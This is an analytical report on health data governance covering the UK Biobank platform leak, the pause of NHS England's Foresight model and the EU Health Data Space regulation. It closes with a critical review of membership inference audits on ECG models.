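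The listed data probably did not include genome sequences, although The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reported that it did. The committee describes the exported data as tables, and UK Biobank has never let researchers download whole genome sequences.

### How the records left a secure platform

Researchers may not remove data from a secure research platform, but they do take out results, such as an average, a graph or a list of genes linked to a disease, because journals need them. The platform therefore needs a way to tell results from participants' records. One way is an output check, or "airlock", in which a person or program inspects every file before it leaves. Andrew Morris, the director of Health Data Research UK, calls this "a critical safeguard" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security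 at UK Biobank*, a collection of scientists' comments.

UK Biobank's platform had no output check. The charity marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable, but researchers could download files they had created themselves, since these were supposed to be results. Someone could open a table of records, alter it, save it as a new file and download that. The contract and the compulsory training forbade this, but no technical control prevented it. The committee believes this is how the data left the platform in all three cases.

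UK Biobank also checks the background of every researcher who applies, but in at least two of the three cases it had never checked the person who exported the data. A stronger login might not have kept these people out either. The platform now uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but a researcher can pass that on to a colleague too. The company that runs the platform looks for unusual downloads, but only after they have happened.

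Some of UK Biobank's own users had warned the charity in a letter that "a nefarious user could trivially export data" from its platform in several ways. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) quoted the letter in April 2025. A month before the listings came to light, medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that no independent body had assessed it against the Five Safes.

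The Five Safes are a widely used set of principles for research access: safe data, safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. UK Biobank says it follows them, and lists its review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs". That review might catch a paper that reveals too much about someone, but it cannot catch a table that a researcher downloads and never publishes.

UK Biobank knew about the gap and was working on it. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that records from family doctors would stay off the platform until an output check existed. UK Biobank's *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026), the notice inviting companies to build part of the system, appeared on 12 February, two months before the anonymous email. The delay was mainly due to the scale of the task. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time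 staff, so it wanted a program to do most of the checking.

That is an obstacle for a platform with tens of thousands of users. But the agreement on family doctors' records shows that the health service considered the existing controls too weak for them. Hospital diagnoses, which can be just as sensitive, were already on the platform under the same controls.

### Copies from before the platform

For most of its history, UK Biobank sent approved researchers the data to analyse on their own computers rather than on a UK Biobank platform. This was normal practice in 2012. Their institutions signed contracts to keep the data secure, not to share them, and to delete them when the project ended, typically after three years.

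Genome sequencing changed this, mainly for practical reasons. The sequences of 500,000 people take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), far too much to send out, so UK Biobank began building a platform in 2020 and opened it to all approved researchers in 2021. Everything else remained downloadable until 2024, when the charity adopted a policy it calls "platform by default".

| Period | Where researchers worked | What they could take away |
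|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2021 | Their own computers | All the data approved for their project |
| 2021 to mid-2024 | Their own computers or the platform | Everything except whole genome sequences |
| Mid-2024 to April 2026 | The platform, with some exemptions | Their own files, with no check for records |

The 2024 policy stopped new downloads, but projects that already had data could keep it until their contracts ran out. About 1,200 such projects were still running in April 2026, and the last should finish by April 2027. UK Biobank introduced exemptions from the download ban after imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, and around 200 institutions have them.

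The contracts that have already ended are more worrying, because about 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted their data. Some may have deleted the data but not filed the paperwork. Even a confirmation is hard to verify, since a file can survive in a backup or on a former student's laptop. UK Biobank has a contractual right to audit deletions, and its committee now wants it to use that right, starting with the riskiest cases.

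Old copies can also leak by accident. Journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers have uploaded participants' data along with their code to GitHub, a code-sharing site. UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking it to remove such material, according to The Next Web's summary of a *Guardian* investigation. One exposed file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reports that UK Biobank has confirmed dozens of accidental exposures.

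Moving every project to the platform would largely prevent new accidents of this kind, because researchers would have no records on their own computers to upload. It would not help with files that strangers have already copied from GitHub. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, who estimates that there were hundreds of public leaks in the past year, told the Science Media Centre that "it is too late already" for those data.

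### Whether anyone could be identified

UK Biobank says it knows of no participant identified against their will. Its committee expresses this as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years, but that rate counts only the cases UK Biobank has heard about.

The words "against their will" matter because the *Guardian* had already identified someone who was willing. According to The Next Web, a reporter used a volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of one major operation to find that person's hospital diagnoses in the leaked data. UK Biobank discounts this case because the volunteer cooperated. The cooperation made the test ethical, but it may not have made the search much easier, because many friends, relatives and colleagues know when someone was born and when they had an operation.

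Rough arithmetic shows why two facts can be enough to identify someone. Participants joined over about four years, at ages 40 to 69, so their birth dates span some 400 months, and about 1,250 people share each month and year of birth. If 1 in 100 of those people has had a hip replacement, that leaves about a dozen. If their operations were spread evenly over 20 years, there is only about a 5% chance that another of them had theirs in the same month as the person being identified.

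The search depends on having dates and knowing that the person took part in the study. The committee's descriptions of the Xianyu listings mention diagnosis codes but no dates, so those tables may have been harder to search than the file on GitHub. One successful test also doesn't show what share of participants someone could find this way. However, the letter to participants that introduces the committee's report says researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information". That goes too far, because month and year of birth is indirectly identifiable information when combined with a medical history.

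The report is more careful than the letter. It accepts that a motivated person could re-identify a participant by combining the data with public information, though not easily, and says there is "a lack of hard evidence" about how large the risk is. It recommends that UK Biobank and other research databases commission an outside study that takes new AI models into account and examines ways of reducing the risk, including coarser data, differential privacy and homomorphic encryption.

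By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. The low number suggests that most were willing to remain in the study. It is weaker evidence that they considered the risk small, since withdrawing cannot bring back copies that have already left UK Biobank's control.

### Closing the platform and reopening it

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April and told researchers to expect it back in early May. Collins's letter set out the first plan, which was to limit the size of the files researchers could export and to monitor exports daily. A size limit would have stopped the largest exports, but ten short columns of data on 500,000 people fit into roughly 25 megabytes, about the size of a few high-quality photographs.

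The committee wanted a stricter condition, under which the platform would stay closed until every file had to pass an output check, at first by hand and later mostly by software. The report's summary schedules the automated check for early 2027, but its detailed timetable lists the check's decision-making software as ready between April and June of that year. In April 2026, the charity had hoped to have the automated check around the end of the year.

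Over the summer, UK Biobank found a way to reopen sooner by blocking all downloads at first, so that there would be nothing to check. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that researchers would return in phases from September. They would be able to run analyses but not download anything, including their results. A manual check of downloads, with limited capacity, would follow later in the year, and the automated check by early 2027.

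UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* added three conditions. Outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each institution had to show that it had deleted data from finished projects. The last condition gives UK Biobank new leverage over institutions that never confirmed deletion, but only over those that still want access.

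The platform was still closed at the end of September. According to Caixin's Chinese news report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins said on 22 October that an independent security firm had found that the platform met its requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. Access now seems to be returning, as the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, refers to the dataset "reopening" in stages.

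The closure cut off analyses that were still running, and users wrote to UK Biobank that they could no longer meet thesis deadlines or finish funded projects on time. UK Biobank postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026). John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, told the Science Media Centre that restrictions delay discoveries and that this harm is "rarely visible". More than 18,000 papers have used the data, so even a short closure probably delayed a lot of research.

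### What would have stopped the export

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that researchers need oversight for as long as they have the data, not just vetting before they get access. That seems right, but audits and logs mostly help catch people afterwards, and preventing the export would have required a technical barrier.

An output check is the most obvious safeguard. The committee says that once a check is in place, an incident like this "should no longer be possible". That is plausible for exports on this scale, because a table with hundreds of thousands of rows of personal data is easy to recognise. The check may miss smaller or better disguised leaks. It also cannot stop anyone from photographing a screen, and the seller in the first case sent screenshots. It would still limit the damage, because copying half a million records that way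 would take impractically long.

Trained models are harder to check. A researcher who trains a neural network on the platform will want to take it away. The network consists of millions of numbers that look nothing like a patient's record, so a checker that only looks for tables of records would let it through. Yet the committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce its training data.

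A stricter platform would not show researchers the records. Rocher points to OpenSAFELY, a British system where researchers send in their code and it runs where the data are stored. Someone with a borrowed account on such a platform can submit code but not browse the tables. The outputs still need checking, because a user could write code that prints out records.

This would not suit everyone. Louise Thomas, who studies medical imaging at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that people who develop new ways of analysing scans have to work with the images directly. Their models can take months to develop and run, which she says is not feasible even on the present platform. Thomas declares an interest as an imaging researcher, but UK Biobank accepted a similar argument when it granted the exemptions.

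Ordinary encryption would have made no difference, because the platform has to decrypt the data for anyone who logs in with a valid account. Homomorphic encryption could have helped, but only if someone other than the researcher held the key. An exported table would then be useless to a buyer. But the results would be encrypted too, and the key holder would have to check each one before decrypting it, because a thief could submit the records themselves as a "result".

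Under federated learning, a researcher at one hospital would never receive other hospitals' records, but could still copy those of their own hospital. UK Biobank's data are already in one place, and much of their value comes from combining each person's scans, blood tests and diagnoses.

Differential privacy would have blocked the export if the platform had released only answers that met a strict limit on how much they could depend on any one person's data. A table of individual records cannot meet such a limit, because each row depends entirely on one person. Software could enforce the rule without 80 members of staff reading files. However, each new answer about the same people reveals a little more about them, so UK Biobank would have to set a limit on the total revealed and divide it among thousands of projects. The more projects it approved, the less accurate each one's results would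 be.

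## Training on a whole country's records in England and the European Union

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained an AI model called Foresight on the de-identified health records of about 57 million people in England. According to NHS England, which runs the country's health service, the records and the model never left its secure research platform. NHS England still paused the project in May 2025, after family doctors learned that the training data included records collected for Covid-19 research and doubted that anyone had permission to use them this way.

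### Predicting the next event in a medical history

Foresight works like a language model, but it predicts medical events rather than words. The researchers turn each patient's coded history into a sequence of tokens, the units a language model reads, representing events such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions. During training, the network learns to predict the next token. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the team used Llama 2, a language model that Meta had made freely available.

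The model forecasts by predicting the next event in a patient's history, adding that prediction to the history, and repeating. Running the forecast many times gives many possible futures for one patient. If a heart attack occurs within a year in 30 out of 100 futures, the estimated risk is 30%. The researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), describe a model that can estimate the chance of any outcome in its vocabulary at any point in time. The researchers suggest using it for preventive care, service planning and simulated clinical trials.

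An earlier version was trained on the records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital in London. The original paper, *Foresight* (2022), also used records from South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust whose patients can opt out of the use of their de-identified data. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the far larger national dataset at more than 10 billion events, or about 175 per person, of over 40,000 types and dated between November 2018 and December 2023.

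The researchers wanted everyone's records because a model learns little about kinds of patients who rarely appear in its training data. Chris Tomlinson, who led the work at UCL, made this argument in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, a May 2025 press release from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH. He expected the greatest benefit for minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom research often leaves out. A disease that affects 1 person in 100,000 would appear in about 15 of the 1.5 million King's patients, but in about 570 of 57 million people.

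But having more patients doesn't make up for missing detail in their records. Richard Dobson, another lead researcher, called the national data "broad but shallow" and hoped to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. If doctors recognise a rare disease mainly from a scan, the model may still learn very little about it from 570 coded histories.

### Records collected for Covid-19

General practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors, keep records that can cover a patient's whole life. In April 2020, a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) backed an emergency scheme to collect coded data from these records. Every practice in England would send data centrally each month so that GPs would not have to answer many separate requests during the pandemic. NHS England (2026) still tells patients that the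 scheme is for Covid purposes, with one exception that the government added in February 2026.

The law required practices to supply the data. Patients could keep theirs out by registering a "Type 1" objection with their practice. England also has a national data opt-out, but it did not stop practices from sending the data, and NHS England generally does not apply it when the data are used for Covid purposes. So whether Foresight was Covid research also affected which patients' opt-outs applied.

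The joint committee said it had not known that anyone was using the GP data to train Foresight. David Wrigley of the BMA told Digital Health News that it was unclear "whether the correct processes were followed" (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, wanted to be sure that data was not "being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). Besides their professional stake, GPs also have a legal one, because each practice is the data controller for its patients' records and its partners are accountable for how they share them (Ali, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, 2026).

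The researchers could reasonably argue that Foresight was Covid research. Its registered title described a model "of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". NHS England defines Covid purposes broadly enough to include the pandemic's indirect effects on access to care, and the pandemic disrupted care for almost every illness. The same research programme had approved studies of gestational diabetes and heart valve surgery during the pandemic.

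But the press release presented Foresight as a general tool for predicting hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses. It mentioned the restriction to Covid research only near the end, where it also said the researchers were exploring how to expand the model's scope.

Foresight's design also makes it hard to limit the purposes the model serves. A conventional study of blood clots after Covid produces findings on that topic, but training Foresight produces a model that can estimate the risk of thousands of different events, most of which have nothing to do with a virus. Restricting the purpose of the training achieves little unless the restriction also covers what people later use the model to predict.

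### Who approved the project

NHS England responded that a group representing GPs had reviewed the agreement under which the researchers received the data. The agreement was with a consortium of universities led by Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that promotes research on health data. The group advised on it in June 2020 and July 2021, according to a minister's written answer (Merron (2025), in *Medical Records*). Both dates are earlier than the start of the Foresight project, which the campaign group medConfidential puts in 2023.

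The agreement let the consortium approve projects through its own oversight committee, which included a representative of the health service. NHS England's independent advisers did not review the projects individually. Merron lists 71 projects, of which only Foresight was on hold. Yet NHS England tells patients that it will consult the BMA and the RCGP on all requests for access to the GP data. The doctors could fairly have expected to be consulted on a new use as unusual as this one.

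An independent review might well have changed the outcome. In its complaint to the UK's privacy regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), medConfidential says that NHS England sent the consortium's pending projects to its own advisers in June 2025, and that the advisers did not support most of them. medConfidential is a fierce critic of HDR UK, but it bases this claim on published minutes.

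### Confidentiality and permission

NHS England also defended the project by describing its security. Only approved researchers could work on the platform, nobody could reach the data from outside, and NHS staff checked all results before they left the platform. These measures protect confidentiality by limiting who can see the data, but the doctors had asked what people had permission to use it for.

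The Five Safes treat the security of the setting and the suitability of the project as separate conditions. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes "safe settings" as an environment that prevents unauthorised access and removal, and "safe projects" as approved projects that use the data appropriately. UK Biobank had approved the projects whose data ended up for sale, but its setting failed. The argument over Foresight is about the project, and nobody has reported a failure of its setting.

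Encryption can keep records confidential, but someone still has to decide which projects to approve, and the dispute over Foresight was about that decision. If NHS England had used homomorphic encryption on every record, the researchers could in principle have trained the same model without being able to read any patient's history, and the GPs would have had the same complaint. Federated learning would have left the records at each practice but still used them for the disputed purpose. Differential privacy would have limited what the model revealed about each patient, but not what anyone did with the model. Encryption can help to enforce a decision about permission, because whoever holds the key can refuse to decrypt the results of an unapproved project.

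Dates can identify people even after their names are removed, as they did in the leaked UK Biobank data. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The researchers' data omit the children's dates of birth but include the dates of her maternity care, and that combination of dates is almost certainly unique to her.

Coded records of this kind therefore generally remain personal data under the GDPR. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data for new purposes, but it treats scientific research with proper safeguards as compatible with the original purpose of collection. The tighter limit on the GP data comes from the government's Covid directions and from what NHS England agreed with the doctors.

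In 2020, GPs' representatives agreed to hand over a nation's records within weeks, on the understanding that the purpose was limited. If that limit turns out to be flexible, they have reason to take longer in the next emergency. The records stayed where they were, no patient was exposed, and people with rare diseases might have gained. But defending the project on the grounds that it harmed nobody would also excuse any other beneficial use of the data, whatever patients and doctors had been told.

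Two American cases from autumn 2026 also raise the question of permission. In a federal lawsuit, parents accuse Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio of failing to get proper consent for Abridge AI, a tool that records and transcribes conversations with clinicians (Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). They allege that the recordings went to the vendor's servers and that the vendor used them to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. In November, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed that people there had entered radiology patients' information into AI tools without the patients' permission and against the institution's policies (Stempniak, in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). The information included diagnoses,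 record numbers and dates, but not names or addresses. Weill Cornell found no evidence that unauthorised people had gained access to it, but suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted.

### Where Foresight stands

NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review. The doctors had also asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator. Little of what followed is public. NHS England updated its advisers in a confidential session that August (NHS England Advisory Group for Data, *AGD minutes*, 2025). The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

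The fullest account of the outcome is in *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, the project's harshest critic. It says the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and accepted that Foresight was a Covid project. But it says the ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. According to medConfidential, the researchers never submitted Foresight to the independent advisers, and the project is still paused.

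The researchers published a preprint about the model in August 2026. According to passages that medConfidential quotes, by the time of the pause they had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset, and had started to evaluate the model's predictions of direct and indirect Covid outcomes. They had not yet asked to take any results off the platform, so nobody outside the project has been able to check how well the national model predicts anything. NHS England says in its case study that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", but those benefits are still unconfirmed.

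The government has also opened the GP data to some research unrelated to Covid. Since February 2026, approved studies can receive the records of participants who gave explicit consent, and of some who lack the capacity to decide (Gray (2026), in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England were the first three studies to seek approval. NHS England calls this "a new purpose" for data that it already collects (*GP data for consented research service*).

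This route would not have covered Foresight, which used people's records without asking them. A version trained only on volunteers' records would avoid the GPs' objection but defeat much of the model's purpose, because it would include far fewer patients with any given rare disease.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union has tried to settle the question of permission in advance through Regulation (EU) 2025/327 on the European Health Data Space. The regulation sets common rules for "secondary use", meaning any use of health data beyond the patient's own care. It does not apply in England, but it addresses the problem of permission that stopped Foresight.

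Anyone who wants to use the data, including a company, must apply to a health data access body, an authority that each member state appoints. The applicant states its purpose and why it needs the data. The body normally has three months to decide, and a permit can last up to ten years and be extended once. Hospitals and other data holders then have to supply the data. Businesses with fewer than ten employees and a small turnover are exempt unless national law includes them, so many small medical practices may not have to supply data.

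The permitted purposes include teaching, scientific research related to health, and improving care. Research explicitly includes training and testing algorithms and AI systems, if the work aims to benefit patients, health professionals or others who use the results. Public bodies can also use the data for public health, policy and official statistics. Developers of a European equivalent of Foresight would therefore have to convince an authority outside the project that their model served one of these purposes, but they would not have to argue that it was about a pandemic.

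The regulation also bans using the data to make decisions that harm the people described, such as refusing someone a job or raising their insurance premium. It forbids using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. Users may not try to re-identify anyone. The heaviest fines are €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These bans apply to data obtained under a permit, but it is less clear how far they apply to a model trained on that data. If an insurer acquired a hospital's model for predicting strokes, it could estimate a customer's risk without applying for a permit. The permit rules would do little to stop the insurer, though other laws might.

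People can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that choice later. An opt-out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued, so someone who opts out after a project gets its permit may remain in that project's training data. Member states can also override opt-outs for some important public purposes, under strict conditions.

An opt-out system keeps the data far more representative than asking for consent, because most people do nothing and their records stay in. But someone who has never heard of the system has not really agreed to anything, and the case for treating their silence as acceptance depends on how well governments publicise the choice. England's new rules for GP data give patients more control, which leaves researchers with less complete data.

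Under the regulation, users receive only anonymous data where that is enough, and otherwise coded records without the means to reverse the coding. All access takes place in a "secure processing environment", the regulation's name for a secure research platform, which only people authorised under the permit can enter. They can download only non-personal data, and the access body must review what they ask to take out. UK Biobank's platform did not have this check when its records leaked.

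None of this applies to projects yet. The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025 and, under its original timetable, applies generally from 26 March 2027. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, when they will cover medical records and data from medical devices, such as ECGs. They will extend to genomic data, clinical trials and research cohorts on 26 March 2031.

### When a trained model counts as personal data

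Since users can download only non-personal data, a developer who wants to download a trained model has to know whether the model is personal data. The European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on this question in December 2024, at the request of the Irish regulator. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if its developer never meant it to reveal anything about the people in the training data.

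Under the opinion, a model is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it, if two likelihoods are insignificant. The first is that someone could extract training data from the model's parameters, and the second is that queries to the model would produce such data, whether or not the user was trying to get them. Both assessments must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators are to judge each model separately and can ask the developer for evidence, including how well the model resists known attacks such as membership inference.

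Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a more permissive view in a discussion paper that July. The authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships between them. On this view, the law applies to a system's inputs and outputs, but not to the model on its own. The Board's test seems better suited to health data, because if a patient's diagnosis can be recovered from a model, the form in which it was stored matters little to the patient.

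medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that a model as large as Foresight may contain patient data in a form that no one can check, so the model should stay on the platform and researchers should take out only their findings. This would work for research but would be awkward for treating patients, because a hospital could use the model only if NHS England released it or the hospital sent its patients' current records to the platform.

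The Board also considered models trained on data that the developers had no legal right to use. Regulators can fine the developer and order it to delete the dataset or even the model. But the Board's view is that the GDPR does not apply to the later use of a truly anonymous model, so the original breach should not make that use unlawful. Data protection law therefore gives patients less control over the uses of a model that better protects the confidentiality of its training data.

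## Working out from an ECG model who was in its training data

One test of whether a trained model is anonymous is how well it resists membership inference, an attack that works out whether a given person's data was in the training set.

The attack works because models often behave differently on their training data. According to *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, they tend to be more confident, or make smaller errors, on records they were trained on than on new ones, especially if they fit the training data too closely.

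A model's high confidence about an ECG is only weak evidence that it trained on that ECG. It may give atrial fibrillation a 97% probability because the ECG was in its training data, or just because the irregular rhythm is obvious. A careful attacker therefore trains "shadow models" on similar data, some with the ECG and some without it, and checks which group's answers the target model's answer resembles. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, a record of the person, and computers to run their own models.

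### What membership reveals

As in the earlier cancer clinic example, membership can reveal a diagnosis that all the training patients share, even if the attacker's record of the person does not show it. In a university news article by Ntumba, Ben Glocker of Imperial College London describes a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Membership in that model's training data would show that someone has cancer, which a routine blood test does not. If a hospital had trained the model on all its patients, membership would reveal much less.

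CHFDB is a small public dataset of day-long ECG recordings from people with congestive heart failure. If a model was trained only on CHFDB, learning that a person's ECG was in its training data would reveal that they have the condition. An attacker who has the ECG could also run a disease-detecting model on it, but such models raise many false alarms, whereas membership points to a diagnosis that a doctor has already made.

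### An audit of four ECG encoders

*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an attacker could work out whose ECGs were used to train a model. Some of the team also worked on the linkage attack described earlier. They studied encoders, which are networks that turn a stretch of ECG into an embedding. Developers can train an encoder once on a large collection of ECGs that aren't labelled with diagnoses, then let others build on it for many tasks.

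Two of the four encoders, SimCLR and TS2Vec, use contrastive learning. The computer makes two slightly altered copies of the same ten seconds of ECG, and the network learns to give them similar embeddings and to give other stretches dissimilar ones. The other two encoders are masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in parts of the signal that the computer has hidden. The researchers trained each design separately on each of five public datasets.

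They then considered three kinds of access that a company might give its customers:

- **A score.** For a masked autoencoder, this is the error it makes when filling in hidden parts of an ECG. A small error suggests that the ECG was in the training data. For a contrastive encoder, it is the similarity between the embeddings of two altered copies.
- **Statistics over many queries.** The attacker collects scores for many stretches of one person's ECG and feeds their average, spread, maximum and 90th percentile into a small network trained to recognise members.
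- **Embeddings.** The attacker receives the embeddings themselves, which some services provide so that customers can search or group recordings.

One ten-second stretch of ECG is weak evidence of whether a person was in the training data, but a day-long recording contains thousands of them. The researchers took up to 2,000 stretches per person. For the simple score attack, they averaged each person's 50 highest scores, reasoning that a few distinctive stretches may reveal that the person was in the training data.

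For the embedding attack, they averaged a person's embeddings into one and measured its distance to those of people already known to be in the training data. The score was

$$\text{score}(s) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert z_s - z_i \rVert$$

where z_s is the person's average embedding and the z_i are the five closest known members. A higher score means the person is closer to them. In each attack, the researchers used a separate group of people to set a threshold that should wrongly accept only 1% of non-members, and then tested it on others.

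The table gives the embedding results for one contrastive encoder and one masked autoencoder. The numbers of members tested are estimates based on which fractions fit the reported percentages.

| Dataset | Members tested (estimate) | SimCLR: AUC | SimCLR: members caught | Masked transformer: AUC | Masked transformer: members caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB (ECG quality tests) | 7 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.610 | 29% |
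| CHFDB (heart failure) | 7 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.550 | 14% |
| LTDB (long-term recordings) | 3 | 0.750 | 67% | 0.510 | 0% |
| MITDB (arrhythmia) | 23 | 0.680 | 35% | 0.540 | 13% |
| SHAREE (high blood pressure) | 69 | 0.690 | 26% | 0.520 | 6% |

Attacking TS2Vec, the other contrastive encoder, gave similar results, including a perfect AUC on BUTQDB and CHFDB. On SHAREE, the largest dataset, the attack identified 28% of members.

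Withholding embeddings would not always help. On BUTQDB, an attack using only the filling-in error of one masked autoencoder reached an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.750 using its embeddings. On SHAREE, the same kind of error-based attack did no better than chance (0.490), although an attack that combined several statistics reached 0.667. Wang and colleagues conclude that the risk depends heavily on the dataset, the training method and what the service reveals. Contrastive encoders tended to leak more through their embeddings, while masked autoencoders often leaked more through their errors.

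The perfect scores come from very few people. PhysioNet's *Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)* (2020) lists only 15 people in total. An attack that catches 65% of members on average would still catch all seven members in a test about one time in 20. The false-positive rate is even less certain. The researchers used as many non-members as members, and one false alarm among seven people is a rate of 14%, so a group that small cannot show whether the true rate is 1%.

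SHAREE gives firmer evidence, but even there a single false positive among the 69 non-members makes the false-positive rate 1.4%. The paper also reports an "attacker advantage", the share of members identified minus the false-positive rate. Wherever an attack identified any members, the reported advantage is exactly one percentage point below the share identified, so the researchers seem to have subtracted their 1% target rather than the measured rate.

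### Recognising the hospital instead of the patient

A more basic problem with the audit is that all the non-members came from other datasets. The researchers chose this because they assumed that a developer would train on nearly everyone in its own dataset, leaving few people to compare. The attack may therefore have learned to recognise which dataset a recording came from, as may have happened in the team's earlier linkage study. BUTQDB is the only one of the five datasets recorded at 1,000 measurements per second, and SHAREE is the only one recorded at 128. The researchers acknowledge that converting the recordings to a common rate may leave detectable traces.

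The embedding attack is especially prone to this problem because it measures how close someone is to known members, not whether the encoder trained on that person. A sixteenth volunteer recorded in Brno with the same equipment but left out of training would probably have an embedding near the rest, so the attack would classify them as a member. The audit included nobody like this. Another useful check would be to repeat the attack with an encoder that had never trained on BUTQDB. If the attack still separated the Brno volunteers from everyone else, memorisation could not be the reason.

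Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, made the comparison that the audit lacks. They trained two DeepECG models to recognise 77 heart conditions, using about a million labelled ECGs from the Montreal Heart Institute. One was first trained on unlabelled ECGs, including some from two other collections. They kept some Montreal patients' ECGs out of training so they could test the attack on outsiders from the same hospital.

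Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues tested an attack that used only a model's 77 scores for an ECG and a standard classifier to guess whether the ECG came from the Montreal training set. The AUC was below 0.6 when the ECGs from outside the training set also came from Montreal patients, but above 0.95 when they came from UK Biobank or MIMIC-IV, a later version of the MIMIC hospital database. This held for both models. The researchers attribute the attack's success to differences between the datasets.

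Equipment probably doesn't explain everything, because the team had filtered and rescaled the other hospitals' ECGs to resemble Montreal's. The patients also differ: the Montreal Heart Institute is a specialist hospital, while UK Biobank's volunteers tend to be healthy. A list of someone's likely heart conditions is therefore strong evidence of which group they belong to, and the attack would work even if the model had memorized nothing about any individual.

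The DeepECG result does not show that the models are safe. The attack was simple and used no shadow models, and an AUC averaged over everyone could hide a few patients who are easy to identify. But the result suggests that much of the success in the encoder audit came from recognising the source.

Wang and colleagues argue that recognising the source is itself a privacy risk, since it could reveal which hospital treated someone or which study they joined. This applies only if the attacker doesn't already know where the recording came from, as a thief who stole it from a hospital would. If the attacker records a new ECG with a different device, it will carry the traces of that device instead. The audit did not test this case, because it queried the encoders with the same recordings they had trained on.

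### How much a match proves

Even if the 26% and 1% from SHAREE are right, the meaning of a match depends on how likely the person was to be a member beforehand. This can be calculated with Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds after a match} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of members caught}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

Here the fraction is 26% divided by 1%, so a match multiplies the odds by 26.

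| Share of candidates who are members | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |

At the rates in the last row, an attacker testing 100,000 people, of whom 100 are members, would correctly flag 26 members and wrongly flag 999 other people. Someone testing a whole city's ECGs would therefore learn little about any one person. As with the linkage attack, a match is much stronger evidence if the attacker already suspects that the person is in the data.

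The lack of a match is much weaker evidence than a match. The attack misses 74% of members, so if half the candidates are members, someone it doesn't flag still has a 43% chance of being a member.

The 96% assumes a false-positive rate of 1%, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 4%, the researchers would still have had a 6% chance of seeing no false positives among 69 people. At 4%, the chance that a match is right would fall to 87% in the first row of the table and 0.6% in the last.

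The problem of recognising the source could matter even more. If all the candidates were patients of the same hospital and the attack only recognised the hospital, it would also flag about 26% of non-members, and the attacker would learn nothing from a match.

### Why an average can hide the risk to one patient

Averages can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose an attacker can identify 10 of the 10,000 patients in a model's training data with certainty but can only guess about the rest. The AUC would be about 0.5005, almost the same as chance, even though those 10 patients would have no protection.

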